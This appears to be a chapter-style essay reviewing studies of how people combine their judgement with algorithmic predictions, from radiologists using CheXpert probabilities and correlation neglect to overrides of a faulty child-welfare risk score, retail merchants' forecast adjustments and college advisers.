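An AI that predicts a probability also gives some indication of when to rely on it. If it puts the chance of a lung condition at 2 per cent, it has found almost no sign of the condition, whereas 45 per cent means that the condition is almost as likely to be present as absent. A doctor could defer to the AI in the first case and trust her own reading in the second. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists benefit from such probabilities. This experiment is separate from the study of fact-checkers in the previous section, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on.

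### X-rays, probabilities and patient histories

The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists worked online, reading chest X-rays from 324 former Stanford patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's history, or both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

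The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It used only the image, so the patient's history was information that only the radiologists could have. For example, a cloudy patch may be fluid, pus or blood, and if the patient has no cough, pneumonia is less likely and cancer more likely. Before they began, participants learned that the AI used only the X-ray, and they looked at 50 examples of its output.

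For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or further tests. The main results cover two broad conditions: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

Most participants (159) read X-rays from 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read X-rays from 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. For the last two groups, the researchers could compare the same person's readings of the same X-ray with and without the AI.

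Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to read every case. The study measures accuracy as agreement with these experts, counting a condition as present if their probability estimates averaged above 50 per cent.

### No gain on average

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined its probabilities with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them, so using both could have improved accuracy.

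Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' answers and the AI's by about 18 per cent, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate. With only the X-ray, their probabilities differed from the experts' verdict by an average of 22.6 percentage points. With the AI as well, the average error was 0.3 points larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having the patient's history reduced the average error by 4 per cent.

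Having the patient's history did not significantly change how much the AI influenced radiologists' readings, although people should normally give an algorithm less weight when they have information it lacks. This is only weak evidence that the radiologists failed to distinguish between having the history and not having it, because the history improved their readings so little that the best weight to give the AI can't have changed much.

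How the AI compares with radiologists depends on whose readings are treated as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues used the other participants' unaided readings as the standard instead of the five experts' opinions, the AI was more accurate than only 43 to 48 per cent of radiologists. AI assistance then appeared to make readings somewhat worse, but this standard is unfair to the AI because radiologists who adjust their readings towards the AI's will tend to move away from the readings of people who never saw it. When the researchers used the five experts' opinions in other ways, the average effect of assistance remained close to zero.

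### Confident and uncertain predictions

The average effect was about zero because the AI helped in some cases and did harm in others. When the AI put the probability of a condition below 20 per cent, seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate. When it put the probability in the middle of the scale, they became less accurate and made wrong recommendations more often.

The original working paper of the same title, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), reported that assistance helped when the AI was confident either that a condition was present or that it was absent. The 2026 version clearly supports this only when the AI was confident of absence. The AI gave few patients a probability above 80 per cent, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where it is nearly sure that someone is ill.

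The researchers also sorted cases by how sure the radiologist had been without the AI. Assistance helped when she had been uncertain but hurt when she had been confident that the condition was absent.

Some of this second pattern could arise without any AI. A radiologist who puts a probability at 5 per cent one day might put it at 10 on another, so if the researchers pick out her lowest answers, her next reading of the same X-rays will tend to be higher. Most of those patients don't have the condition, so the second reading will look worse even if she saw no AI prediction in between. Sorting by the AI's probability avoids this problem because that number doesn't change between readings, so the evidence that uncertain predictions do harm is stronger.

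It is surprising that an unhelpful prediction makes a radiologist do worse, since she could ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues infer that she makes two errors. She gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to her own, and she treats the two as independent although both come largely from the same X-ray. The first error can waste good advice, but only the second can by itself make her do worse than she would have with no advice.

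### Counting the same evidence twice

The second error is a form of correlation neglect. The following example uses invented numbers and is easiest to work through in odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 75 per cent is odds of 3.

Suppose that one in five patients like this one has the disease, which is odds of 0.25. Three clues point to it:

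- a shadow on the X-ray, three times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it
- a cough, twice as common
- a faint texture in the image, also twice as common

Each clue multiplies the odds of disease by its likelihood ratio, as long as the clues are independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it.

The radiologist knows about the shadow and the cough, so her odds are 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5, a probability of 60 per cent. The AI uses the shadow and the texture and also arrives at 60 per cent. Someone with all three clues would have odds of 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 3, so the best answer is 75 per cent.

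The radiologist can see that the AI's evidence multiplied the odds by 6. If she treats that evidence as independent of hers, she multiplies her own odds by 6 and gets odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. This counts the shadow twice and makes her odds three times too high.

The damage this does depends on what the two readings have in common. In every row of the next table, the radiologist's reading and the AI's are both 60 per cent.

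| Evidence that the two share | Best answer | Adding the AI's evidence in full | Adding it at a quarter of its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| The shadow | 75% | 90% | 70% |
| All of it | 60% | 90% | 70% |

Adding the AI's evidence to the radiologist's at full strength gives the right answer when the two readings share no evidence, but an answer 30 points too high when they share all of it. Adding it at a quarter of its strength is more accurate in the second and third rows and much less accurate in the first. No single weight suits all three rows. Because the radiologist sees the same numbers in each, she has to know what the AI's number is based on to choose a weight.

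Ignoring the overlap can also move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the shadow is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, and is her only clue, so she is again at 60 per cent. The AI uses the same shadow and a reassuring texture that halves the odds, which gives 0.25 × 6 × ½ = 0.75, or 43 per cent. She should adopt the AI's answer, because it uses all of her evidence and one more clue. But the AI's odds are three times the starting odds of 0.25, so if she ignores the overlap, she treats its answer as evidence for the disease and multiplies her own odds by 3. She ends at 82 per cent, even though the texture, the only clue she lacked, should have lowered her estimate.

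### Evidence for the two errors

To estimate both errors, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that can be written as

final odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

where the strength is the number by which the AI's evidence multiplies the odds. An ideal reader would have b and d equal to 1 and would count only the evidence that she did not already have. The version that fitted the radiologists best instead used the strength that the AI's evidence would have if it were independent of theirs. In that version, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26. A b of 0.26 turns a sixfold increase in the odds into an increase of about 1.6 times.

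This can explain why uncertain predictions did harm. About 15 per cent of the cases in the study were positive, so an AI probability of 30 per cent sounds doubtful but is twice the usual rate. If a radiologist thinks the probability is 40 per cent and then sees the AI's 30, the estimated weights imply that she will raise her estimate to about 47 per cent. If the AI's 30 is based mainly on the same shadow that worried her, she should lower it instead. On average, when the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists gave higher probabilities with its help than without, whereas an ideal reader would have given lower ones.

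For each reading, the researchers then estimated how much the AI's evidence would seem to add if one ignored the overlap, and compared that with how much it actually added.

| How the AI's evidence looks if one ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Change in the average miss with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25% | 9.5 points smaller |
| Right direction, too strong | 52% | 3.2 points larger |
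| Wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points larger |

The large gain in a quarter of the readings almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the rest, so the average effect was close to zero. The model predicts the direction of all three changes but underestimates their size. For instance, it predicts a gain of only 1.8 points in the first group. The researchers sorted these readings partly by the radiologist's unaided answer, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between two readings of the same X-ray.

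The evidence for the first error is weaker. When the team corrected the radiologists' own probabilities to match how often the conditions were present, the estimates became 0.60 for b and 0.64 for d. By these estimates, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence nearly the same weight as their own. The version that ignored the overlap still fitted best, so that finding holds with or without the correction. The team did not preregister this part of the analysis.

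The radiologists made the error even though they had learned that the AI used the same X-ray as they did. Evidently, people can know what a prediction is based on and still misjudge how much new information it gives them.

### When the overlap outweighs the new information

Amin and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a person's information must overlap with an AI's before the AI's help becomes harmful. In their model, the person and the AI each average a set of clues about some quantity. The clues come from a large pool, all are equally informative, and some are in both sets. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She knows how reliable both averages are, and her only mistake is to treat them as independent.

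The effect of assistance then splits into two parts:

improvement = value of the AI's added information − cost of the person's distortion

The first part is what an ideal user would gain from the AI. The second is the expected squared distance between the ideal user's answer and hers. This split holds for any kind of mistake if one measures error by squared distance or by one of several similar methods.

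For correlation neglect, the model gives a formula. Precision here means 1 divided by the variance, so more clues mean more precision.

error with the AI = 1/T + 2 × overlap × (AI's precision) / T²

T is the sum of the precision of general background knowledge, the person's precision and the AI's precision. The first term is the error she would have if the two sources were independent, and the second is the extra error caused by their overlap.

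Suppose background knowledge is worth two clues, the person has eight, and the AI has four. The table sets her error without the AI at 100.

| AI clues she already has | Value of added information | Cost of distortion | Error with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 29 | 0 | 71 |
| 1 of 4 | 19 | less than 1 | 82 |
| 2 of 4 | 10 | 2 | 92 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 5 | 102 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 12 | 112 |

More overlap does damage twice over, because the AI has less to add and the person misuses more of what it gives her. In the model, assistance always helps if the overlap is below one half. Above that, it helps only if

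AI's precision > (background precision + person's precision) × (2 × overlap − 1)

With an overlap of three quarters, the AI in the example would need more than five clues to be useful, but it has only four. An AI with eight clues, six of them shared, would reduce her error to 93. A better AI can therefore help her where a weaker one makes her less accurate. But as the AI improves further, it would eventually do better without her, which would never happen with an ideal user. If the overlap is high enough, the two together never beat the better of them alone, however good the AI is.

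Amin and colleagues treat overlap as a fixed property of a field, such as reading chest X-rays. But it also varies from patient to patient, as the shadow example shows. An AI that helps on average could therefore still mislead a radiologist when it relies on what she has already seen.

The thresholds also don't apply directly to people who both trust an AI too little and double-count the evidence they share with it. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, adds trust to the model and finds that the first error can partly offset the second. The quarter-strength column in the earlier table shows how. Persuading radiologists to give the AI more weight, without teaching them to allow for the overlap, could therefore make them less accurate when they and the AI share most of their evidence.

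### Giving each case to one or the other

If radiologists can't combine their own readings with an AI's well, a hospital could stop asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a rule based on the AI's probability for each case assigned the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI's help. They put a price on missed diagnoses and false alarms and included a cost of $10 for each case a radiologist read.

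Combining a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction was rarely the best option. The AI helped radiologists most when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but in those cases the AI alone was even more accurate, and using it saved radiologists no time. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it.

For cloudy patches in the lungs, the best rule assigned almost every case to the AI if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If a missed diagnosis was extremely costly, radiologists took part in 51 per cent of cases, working alone in most of them. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, the most accurate rule reduced the cost of errors and saved $4.90 a case in radiologists' time. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the rule would give them the AI's help far more often.

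This proposal bases the decision about when to defer entirely on the AI's confidence instead of leaving it to the person. But Meehl's cinema formula gives the same probability whether or not someone has broken a leg. Likewise, if an X-ray looks clear but the patient's history points to cancer, the AI would give a low probability of cancer and the rule would send the case to the AI alone. This excludes the radiologist, who could have caught the cancer, though such cases may be rare enough for the rule to be worthwhile on average.

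The calculation also treats each condition separately, but a patient may have several. If a radiologist has to open the X-ray to check the heart, letting the AI decide about the lungs saves little time. Nobody has yet tried the rule on the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently if they knew a system had already picked out the hard cases for them, and that training or experience might correct the errors that make the rule attractive. Amin and colleagues suggest instead training the AI to predict what the person is likely to miss, which would reduce the overlap.

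A broader objection is that radiology may be a special case. *Against human-AI collaboration*, a 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, accepts the result as a warning but is more hopeful about other work. Its writer was "pretty sure" that he and Google's AI did better together than either would alone, though this is only one person's impression. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI.

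Bennouna offers some evidence on this from ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with a chatbot's help. Assistance raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, although they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, is still estimated to do better answering alone, while people using the weaker Llama-3.1-8b are estimated to be at the boundary of the region where the two do better together. Correcting how much people trust the AI would add about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

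## Overrides at work in child welfare, retail and college advising

The radiologists were professionals, but they read old X-rays for a study, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. People who use an algorithm in their everyday job have more at stake and often know more about the case, so they may be better at recognising when to override the algorithm. Researchers have studied such decisions at a child welfare hotline, a chain of car-parts shops and a university.

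### A faulty risk score at a hotline

Anyone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who suspects child abuse or neglect can phone a hotline. A call worker then either screens the call in, which sends a social worker to investigate the family, or screens it out. In August 2016, the county gave its workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records about the family to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. One of its two models estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from the home, and the other estimates how likely someone is to call about the child again. Workers see the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the call, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

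The county later discovered some scores were wrong. Database queries had returned zeros instead of the real values, so a parent with a criminal record, for example, might have counted as having none. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were too low and others too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared both sets with the workers' decisions. They left out calls without a score, calls the law required workers to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls.

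Workers used the tool. They screened in about 45 per cent of calls both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among calls whose correct score warranted a flag. They did not always follow the displayed score, however. When it was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of the calls for which it was too low and about 30 per cent of the rest. They also screened in about 30 per cent of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose correct score was that low. Overall, their decisions followed the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the displayed ones.

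Workers had less success with calls whose scores were too high. They treated most of these calls much like correctly scored ones, except at the top of the scale. They screened in 66 per cent of all flagged calls and 57 per cent of those the tool had flagged by mistake. But a later analysis of much the same data contains only 41 mistaken flags, so the 9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The workers heard the call, which the tool never used, and could open the county's records, which still had the correct values for facts the tool had wrongly received as zeros. They had also learned to do the job without a score, so they knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and experience probably helped, but leave open whether workers who had always had a score would do as well. The tool displayed only a number, without the inputs behind it. Seeing the inputs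 might have helped workers spot the false zeros, or it might have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records.

A worker who believes a high score could still override it and screen the call out, because the decision to investigate also depends on the county's resources and on how recently someone investigated the family.

### Correcting an error without noticing it

These results show that workers gave the displayed score a weight below 1. They don't show that workers trusted it less when it was wrong, because giving it the same weight every time would produce the same pattern. Suppose two calls both have a displayed score of 12, but the correct scores are 12 and 18. A worker who has heard the callers and read the records would score the calls 12 and 18 on her own. If she gives the displayed score a weight of 0.5 each time, she ends at 12 and 15. If she screens in anything above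 14, she sends someone only to the second family, without suspecting that the displayed score was wrong. The researchers could not calculate the weights, because the data don't include the workers' initial predictions.

Calls whose correct score would have triggered a flag provide better evidence. Workers screened in about the same share of these calls whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If workers had given the score a constant weight, that share should have fallen as the displayed score fell, provided that the calls were equally serious. Workers may therefore have given less weight to the scores with the largest errors.

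But the calls were probably not equally serious. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's 2022 follow-up, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, returns to the fault and covers 23,626 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. It compares calls with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that workers would screen the call in were about 1.7 times as high as when it was correct, although a low score should, if anything, have made them less likely to do so.

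Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the fault did not affect families at random and that those whose scores were too low were at higher risk. This is plausible, since a false zero changes nothing for a family with no history in the records. Once screened in, these calls also had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services for the family or a reopened case. The team concludes that workers avoided *errors of omission*, which here means screening out a serious call because its score was too low. The results are good evidence that workers still acted on other information when the score was low, but they do not settle whether workers gave the score less weight in those calls.

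The follow-up also looked for *errors of commission*, in which a worker screens in a less serious call because its score is too high. Workers seemed more likely to screen in the 41 calls with mistaken flags than similar calls without a flag, and the mistakenly flagged calls they screened in seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance. If the pattern is real, workers may have followed the flag more often when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could still have overridden mistaken flags more often than correct ones, as the earlier figures of 57 and 66 per cent suggest.

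People sometimes resist a high recommendation better than a low one. The follow-up describes a 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations with clerical mistakes. When a mistake made the recommendation for a violent offence too lenient, the judges gave more lenient sentences, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh.

Few of the hotline's scoring errors were large. Among calls whose correct score was high enough for a flag, only 10 per cent had a displayed score off by more than 5 points. A worker who saw 15 when the correct score was 19 still knew that the call was risky. The evidence on badly wrong scores therefore comes from few calls.

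The researchers could not check how workers had treated the same kinds of calls before the tool existed, because neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault to identify which earlier calls it would have affected. If workers had already screened in an unusually large share of those calls, the high rates under the faulty scores would be weak evidence of how workers responded to the fault.

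### Calls that nobody investigated

It is also hard to know how often the workers were right. A social worker visits a family only if a call worker screens the call in, so the county doesn't find out what visits to the other families would have revealed. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. The table shows its extent for displayed scores between 11 and 15, using approximate figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues.

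| Per 100 calls | Screened in | Screened in and led to services | Never investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed score too low | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Displayed score correct or too high | 30 | 4 or 5 | 70 |

Workers screened in twice as many calls from the first group as from the second, and a much larger share of those led to services. If workers choose the most worrying calls first, screening in more of them should lower that share, so the calls in the first group do seem to have been more serious. But nobody investigated the other 40 calls in the first group or the other 70 in the second, and either set could include no families that needed help or dozens of them. Workers evidently resisted low scores, but nobody can tell how many serious calls they missed.

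The measure of success is also imperfect, because another official judges whether to offer services. The "correct" score is the one the tool would have displayed without the fault, and it may still be wrong about the child. The removal model also has a selective labels problem, because the removals it predicts follow an investigation.

Other kinds of work avoid this problem. A company can compare hand-adjusted forecasts with the sales of every product it stocks, and the radiology experiment had experts read every X-ray. In child welfare, investigating a random sample of screened-out calls would help, but it would put some families through investigations that workers thought unnecessary.

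### Merchants and car parts

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to test call workers by showing them false scores at random. A retailer can experiment more freely, letting software decide in some shops and staff in others.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool recommended removing certain products from certain shops, and the retailer's merchants could override it and keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the tool in about 15 per cent of the shops, chosen at random, and the merchant's decision in the rest. This design deals with much of the selective labels problem, because researchers can use sales in the shops where a merchant kept a product to estimate what it would have earned in the shops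 that dropped it.

On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They increased profitability for products in their growth stage, when sales are still rising, but reduced it for mature and declining products. In most of the researchers' checks of this result, the gain on a growth product was between two and a half and four times the loss on a mature or declining one. The average effect was still negative, so growth products must have been a small minority.

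Merchants may do better with growth products because past sales are a poor guide to future ones. For example, a merchant might know that a car model that sold well a few years ago will soon need new brakes, though few owners have bought any yet. Once the product is mature, the sales records reflect most of what she knows.

The pattern does not prove that merchants could tell which recommendations were wrong, though. As with the release predictions, even random overrides would do better where the tool was wrong more often. The retailer could still use the result by letting merchants override the tool only for growth products. The experiment also can't show how far merchants would adjust a prediction, because they could only keep or drop a product.

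Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain that did measure the size of adjustments. Merchants could change the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used, and this time their changes increased profitability by 4.92 per cent on average compared with full automation.

The experiment covered 17,476 products, of which only 521 were in their growth stage. For those, the average squared forecast error was 61 per cent lower when merchants could change the forecast. For established products, the error was almost exactly the same whether or not they could change it. Overrides helped with growth products in both experiments, but their average effect across all products differed. In the first experiment, merchants could only keep products that the tool had selected for removal. In the second,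 they could raise or lower a forecast, and an algorithm still used the adjusted forecast. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

In the web appendix to the later experiment, Kesavan and colleagues also work out when an adjustment reduces the random part of a forecast's error. The final error is the algorithm's error plus the adjustment, so

change in error variance = variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the adjustments with the algorithm's errors

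Adjustments add variation, so they help only if the covariance is negative and more than half as large as their variance. The merchants' adjustments had a variance of about 2,361 and a covariance of about −2,065. Adding twice the covariance to the variance gives 2,361 − 4,130, a reduction of about 1,769. Dividing the covariance by the variance shows that when a merchant raised a forecast by 100 units, the algorithm had typically been about 87 units too low. The merchants' adjustments were therefore close to the right size, unlike the upward adjustments of the manufacturers' planners. However, large adjustments dominate this calculation, so it is not much evidence about the many small ones.

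The merchants were much worse at choosing which forecasts to leave alone. They changed about 80 per cent of the forecasts for established products, by an average of 13 to 17 per cent, but this made the forecasts no more accurate overall. Accuracy is not the only aim of a change, and the researchers stress that better forecasts do not necessarily increase profits. But the merchants changed forecasts for established products at nearly the same rate whether the products had high profit margins (82 per cent) or low ones (79 per cent), and only the high-margin products became more profitable.

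### Advisers at Georgia State University

College advisers often meet several times a year with the students an algorithm makes predictions about. In 2016, Georgia State University assigned 520 new students to specially trained advisers, who could see a software prediction of how much support each student needed. Another 517 had standard advisers. After four years, the average grade in the first group was 0.16 points higher. The specially trained advisers also had only about 150 students each, compared with the university's usual 300 or so, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from their judgement or the software.

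In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of that judgement in the advisers' records. After each meeting, an adviser noted which of 20 actions she had taken, such as correcting a student's timetable or drawing up a plan for the whole degree. The researchers analysed 3,507 meetings with 424 students.

Their test starts by pairing students whose backgrounds at enrolment were nearly identical, including their school grades and family finances. The team did not match students on race, because the university's warning systems don't use it. Suppose an adviser draws up a degree plan with one student in a pair but not with the other. If the plan has no effect, and the adviser's choice reflects nothing beyond the data used for matching, swapping which student is recorded as having the plan should make no difference on average. The team randomly swapped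 advisers' recorded actions within pairs many times and checked whether the real actions matched the students' later results more closely than the shuffled ones did. They also checked whether the real actions matched less closely, because advisers may do most for students who are likely to struggle.

Five of the 20 actions passed the test. Students tended to get high grades in a term when their adviser drew up a degree plan with them, and to enrol for the next term when their adviser recommended a timetable. High grades were less common among students whose adviser corrected their timetable, warned them about their progress or told them to make an appointment. These five actions made up 5,615 of the 8,385 that advisers recorded, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that 67 per cent of recorded actions were "potentially expertly targeted".

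That estimate counts every use of the five actions, even when an adviser did the same thing for everyone. For example, advisers recommended a timetable to most students by default. They used their skill in deciding what to put in it, such as when one chose classrooms close together for a student who could not walk far.

The test also can't establish expertise. Schechtman and colleagues count an action as expertly targeted only if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of a factor the algorithm did not use, and that factor makes the action work better. They prove that records of students' data, advisers' actions and later results can never show that all three conditions hold. An adviser whose degree plans help exactly the right students could leave the same records as one whose plans have no effect but go to students who would have done well anyway.

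The researchers read the advisers' notes to understand their reasons. Some notes described circumstances that a database would probably miss, such as a student with no permanent home, or one who was at university mainly to please their father. Other notes weakened the case that advisers were drawing on expertise. Students often asked for help with next term's timetable, and a student who asks for that probably intends to return whatever the adviser recommends. When advisers told students to make an appointment, the most common reason by far was low engagement, such as a missed appointment, which software could also record.

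Another weakness is that the matching used only what the university knew when students enrolled. Suppose the software flagged a student for poor grades in the second year, and the adviser simply acted on the warning. Her action would predict the student's results better than the enrolment data could, so it would pass the test even though she had used no information of her own. The researchers could not check for this because they did not have the risk predictions or the details of the model. For the same reason, they could not tell when an adviser had overridden a prediction or by how much.

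### Information, visible errors and feedback

The three groups of staff differed in what they knew, how they might notice an error and what they could learn from the results.

| | Information beyond the algorithm's | How an error might show | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call workers | The call, and records that had reached the tool as zeros | A family's records did not fit its score | Findings only for calls they screened in |
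| Merchants | Knowledge of products and their markets | Demand was likely to differ from past sales | Sales only where shops stocked the product |
| Advisers | Students' health, plans, motives and home lives | A student's account did not fit the prediction | Grades and enrolment for all their students |

The call workers' advantage over the radiologists had little to do with experience. The radiologists relied on mostly the same evidence as the AI, but the hotline tool's fault was in how it retrieved records, so a worker who opened them herself would not repeat its mistake. Her judgement was therefore most useful in the cases where the score was wrong. The result might have been less encouraging if the errors had been in the records themselves.

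The advisers could learn the most from experience because they saw later results for every student, including those they had done nothing special for, though they could not see how the same student would have done with different advice. Call workers who screened out a serious call might find out only if someone called again. A merchant who dropped a product that would have sold well would never see the sales she had missed. Staff in both of these jobs could become confident about overrides they had never been able to check.

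None of these studies gave staff and laboratory participants the same cases, so they cannot show whether experience makes people better at telling ordinary cases from exceptional ones. The hotline provides the best evidence that staff can act on what an algorithm has missed, but the merchants' frequent overrides for established products show that experienced people can also override an algorithm when doing so helps little. A hotline could test its workers more directly by asking them to record their own risk score before showing them the tool's score. Researchers could then calculate how much weight workers gave to correct and incorrect scores, although they still wouldn't know the outcomes of calls that workers screened out.

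## Explanations of over- and under-adjustment

In the demand experiment, people moved too far from the algorithm's prediction when it was about right and stayed too close to it when it was badly wrong. Neither a general distrust of algorithms nor a general faith in them explains why the same people made both errors within 20 products, since distrust could explain only the first error and faith only the second. Psychologists and economists have suggested several mechanisms that might explain the pattern, though some account for only one of the errors.

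### Averaging as a habit

Most advice comes from other people, who often know about as much as the person they are advising. Averaging the two people's estimates works well in that situation. If their errors are independent and equally large, the average has a typical error about 29 per cent smaller than either estimate's.

Averaging two people's estimates can help even when one person is more accurate. The squared error of an equally weighted average is a quarter of the sum of the two squared errors, so the average is more accurate than either estimate as long as neither person's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the other's. Two colleagues with similar training will often fall within that range, so someone who always averages their own estimate with a colleague's seldom needs to ask which is better.

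An algorithm can fall outside the range in both directions. In the earlier illustration, the person's typical error is 7.5 times the algorithm's on ordinary products, while the algorithm's is 2.5 times the person's on exceptional ones. Averaging then gives the algorithm too little weight in ordinary cases and too much in exceptional ones, so this explanation predicts both over-adjustment and under-adjustment.

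The averaging explanation fits the finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that more than 82 per cent of final predictions lay between the participant's own and the algorithm's. The weights fit less well, because participants in the second experiment moved only about a third of the way to the algorithm's prediction. People can also produce such an average weight without combining the two predictions. Someone who adopts the algorithm's prediction in 35 cases out of 100 and keeps her own in the other 65 gives the algorithm an average weight of 0.35.

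A fixed habit of averaging can't explain the results, mainly because participants who saw only exceptional products gave the algorithm less weight than those who saw only ordinary ones. People may fall back on averaging when they can't tell how good the advice is, but that doesn't explain why they can't tell.

### Anchoring on the algorithm or on oneself

Anchoring, which came up in the apartment experiments, can occur even when the number is irrelevant to the question. In the best-known demonstration, which Collins retells, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25 per cent on average, and people who saw 65 guessed 45 per cent.

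With an algorithm, the effect should depend on which prediction comes first. A person who sees the algorithm's prediction before making her own may stay too close to it in every case and so adjust it too little, which does not do much harm in ordinary cases but does a lot in exceptional ones. If she makes her own prediction first, she may stay too close to that instead and adjust the algorithm's prediction too much, which wastes good advice in ordinary cases but helps in exceptional ones.

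Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, tested whether it matters if people make their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. They asked 531 online workers to estimate the chance that offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. After some practice, about half the workers saw the algorithm's estimate alongside each offender's description. The rest gave their own estimate first, then saw the algorithm's and could revise theirs.

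Workers who saw the algorithm's estimate straight away ended an average of 16.1 percentage points from it, compared with 13.3 for those who answered before seeing it. If people anchored on the algorithm, the first group should have ended closer. Those who answered first gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.37. Both groups were right about 57 or 58 per cent of the time when they had to say whether the offender was rearrested.

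The result is evidence against strong anchoring on the algorithm's prediction, but the design may have hidden a weaker effect. People who are shown a second opinion just after answering may take it as a request to reconsider. Participants who answered first reported revising 59 per cent of their risk estimates because of the algorithm, compared with 36 per cent for the others. Fogliato and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Green and Chen in which people who recorded their own answers first then predicted better. The distances are averages over all offenders, so anchoring might still occur in cases that the algorithm gets badly wrong.

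Collins's more basic objection is that following good advice is not a bias. His example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice cases to match. In the main task of the second experiment, the AI was right only about 60 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, workers who saw its advice did worse than those who saw none, which Rastogi and colleagues attributed to anchoring bias.

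Collins replies that the workers had good reason to trust the AI. They would have had to ignore it to do as well as the unaided group on the students it got wrong, and they did much better than that group on the students it got right. He also points out that every condition that led workers to follow less of the wrong advice also led them to follow less of the right advice. Such conditions change how much people rely on the AI overall but don't make them better at choosing when to rely on it.

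He thinks people more often anchor too little than too much. He looked at data from the 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues on participants who had chosen to use a model and could then adjust its forecasts. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 points were about as accurate as the model, and those who could change ten forecasts freely were less accurate. This supports Collins for ordinary cases, but the study did not identify exceptional ones.

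### Seeing too many exceptions

In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) argued that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions to it, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Every patient has something distinctive, and a clinician looking for an exception can usually find something that resembles one. This predicts that people will depart from the formula too often in ordinary cases, and that they will also depart from it in exceptional cases, when they should.

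A person can see too many exceptions even if she is quite good at recognising them. Suppose she spots 80 per cent of the exceptional cases but also mistakes 10 per cent of the ordinary ones for exceptions.

| Exceptional cases per 1,000 | Real exceptions she spots | Ordinary cases she mistakes for exceptions | Share of her overrides that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
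| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

She is equally good at telling exceptions from ordinary cases in every row. In the demand experiment, where half the mixed group's products were exceptional, nine in ten of her overrides would have been justified, but in a job where one case in 50 is exceptional, six in seven would be mistakes. To do well in that job, she would have to require much stronger evidence before overriding, and people may not raise their standard enough when exceptions are rare.

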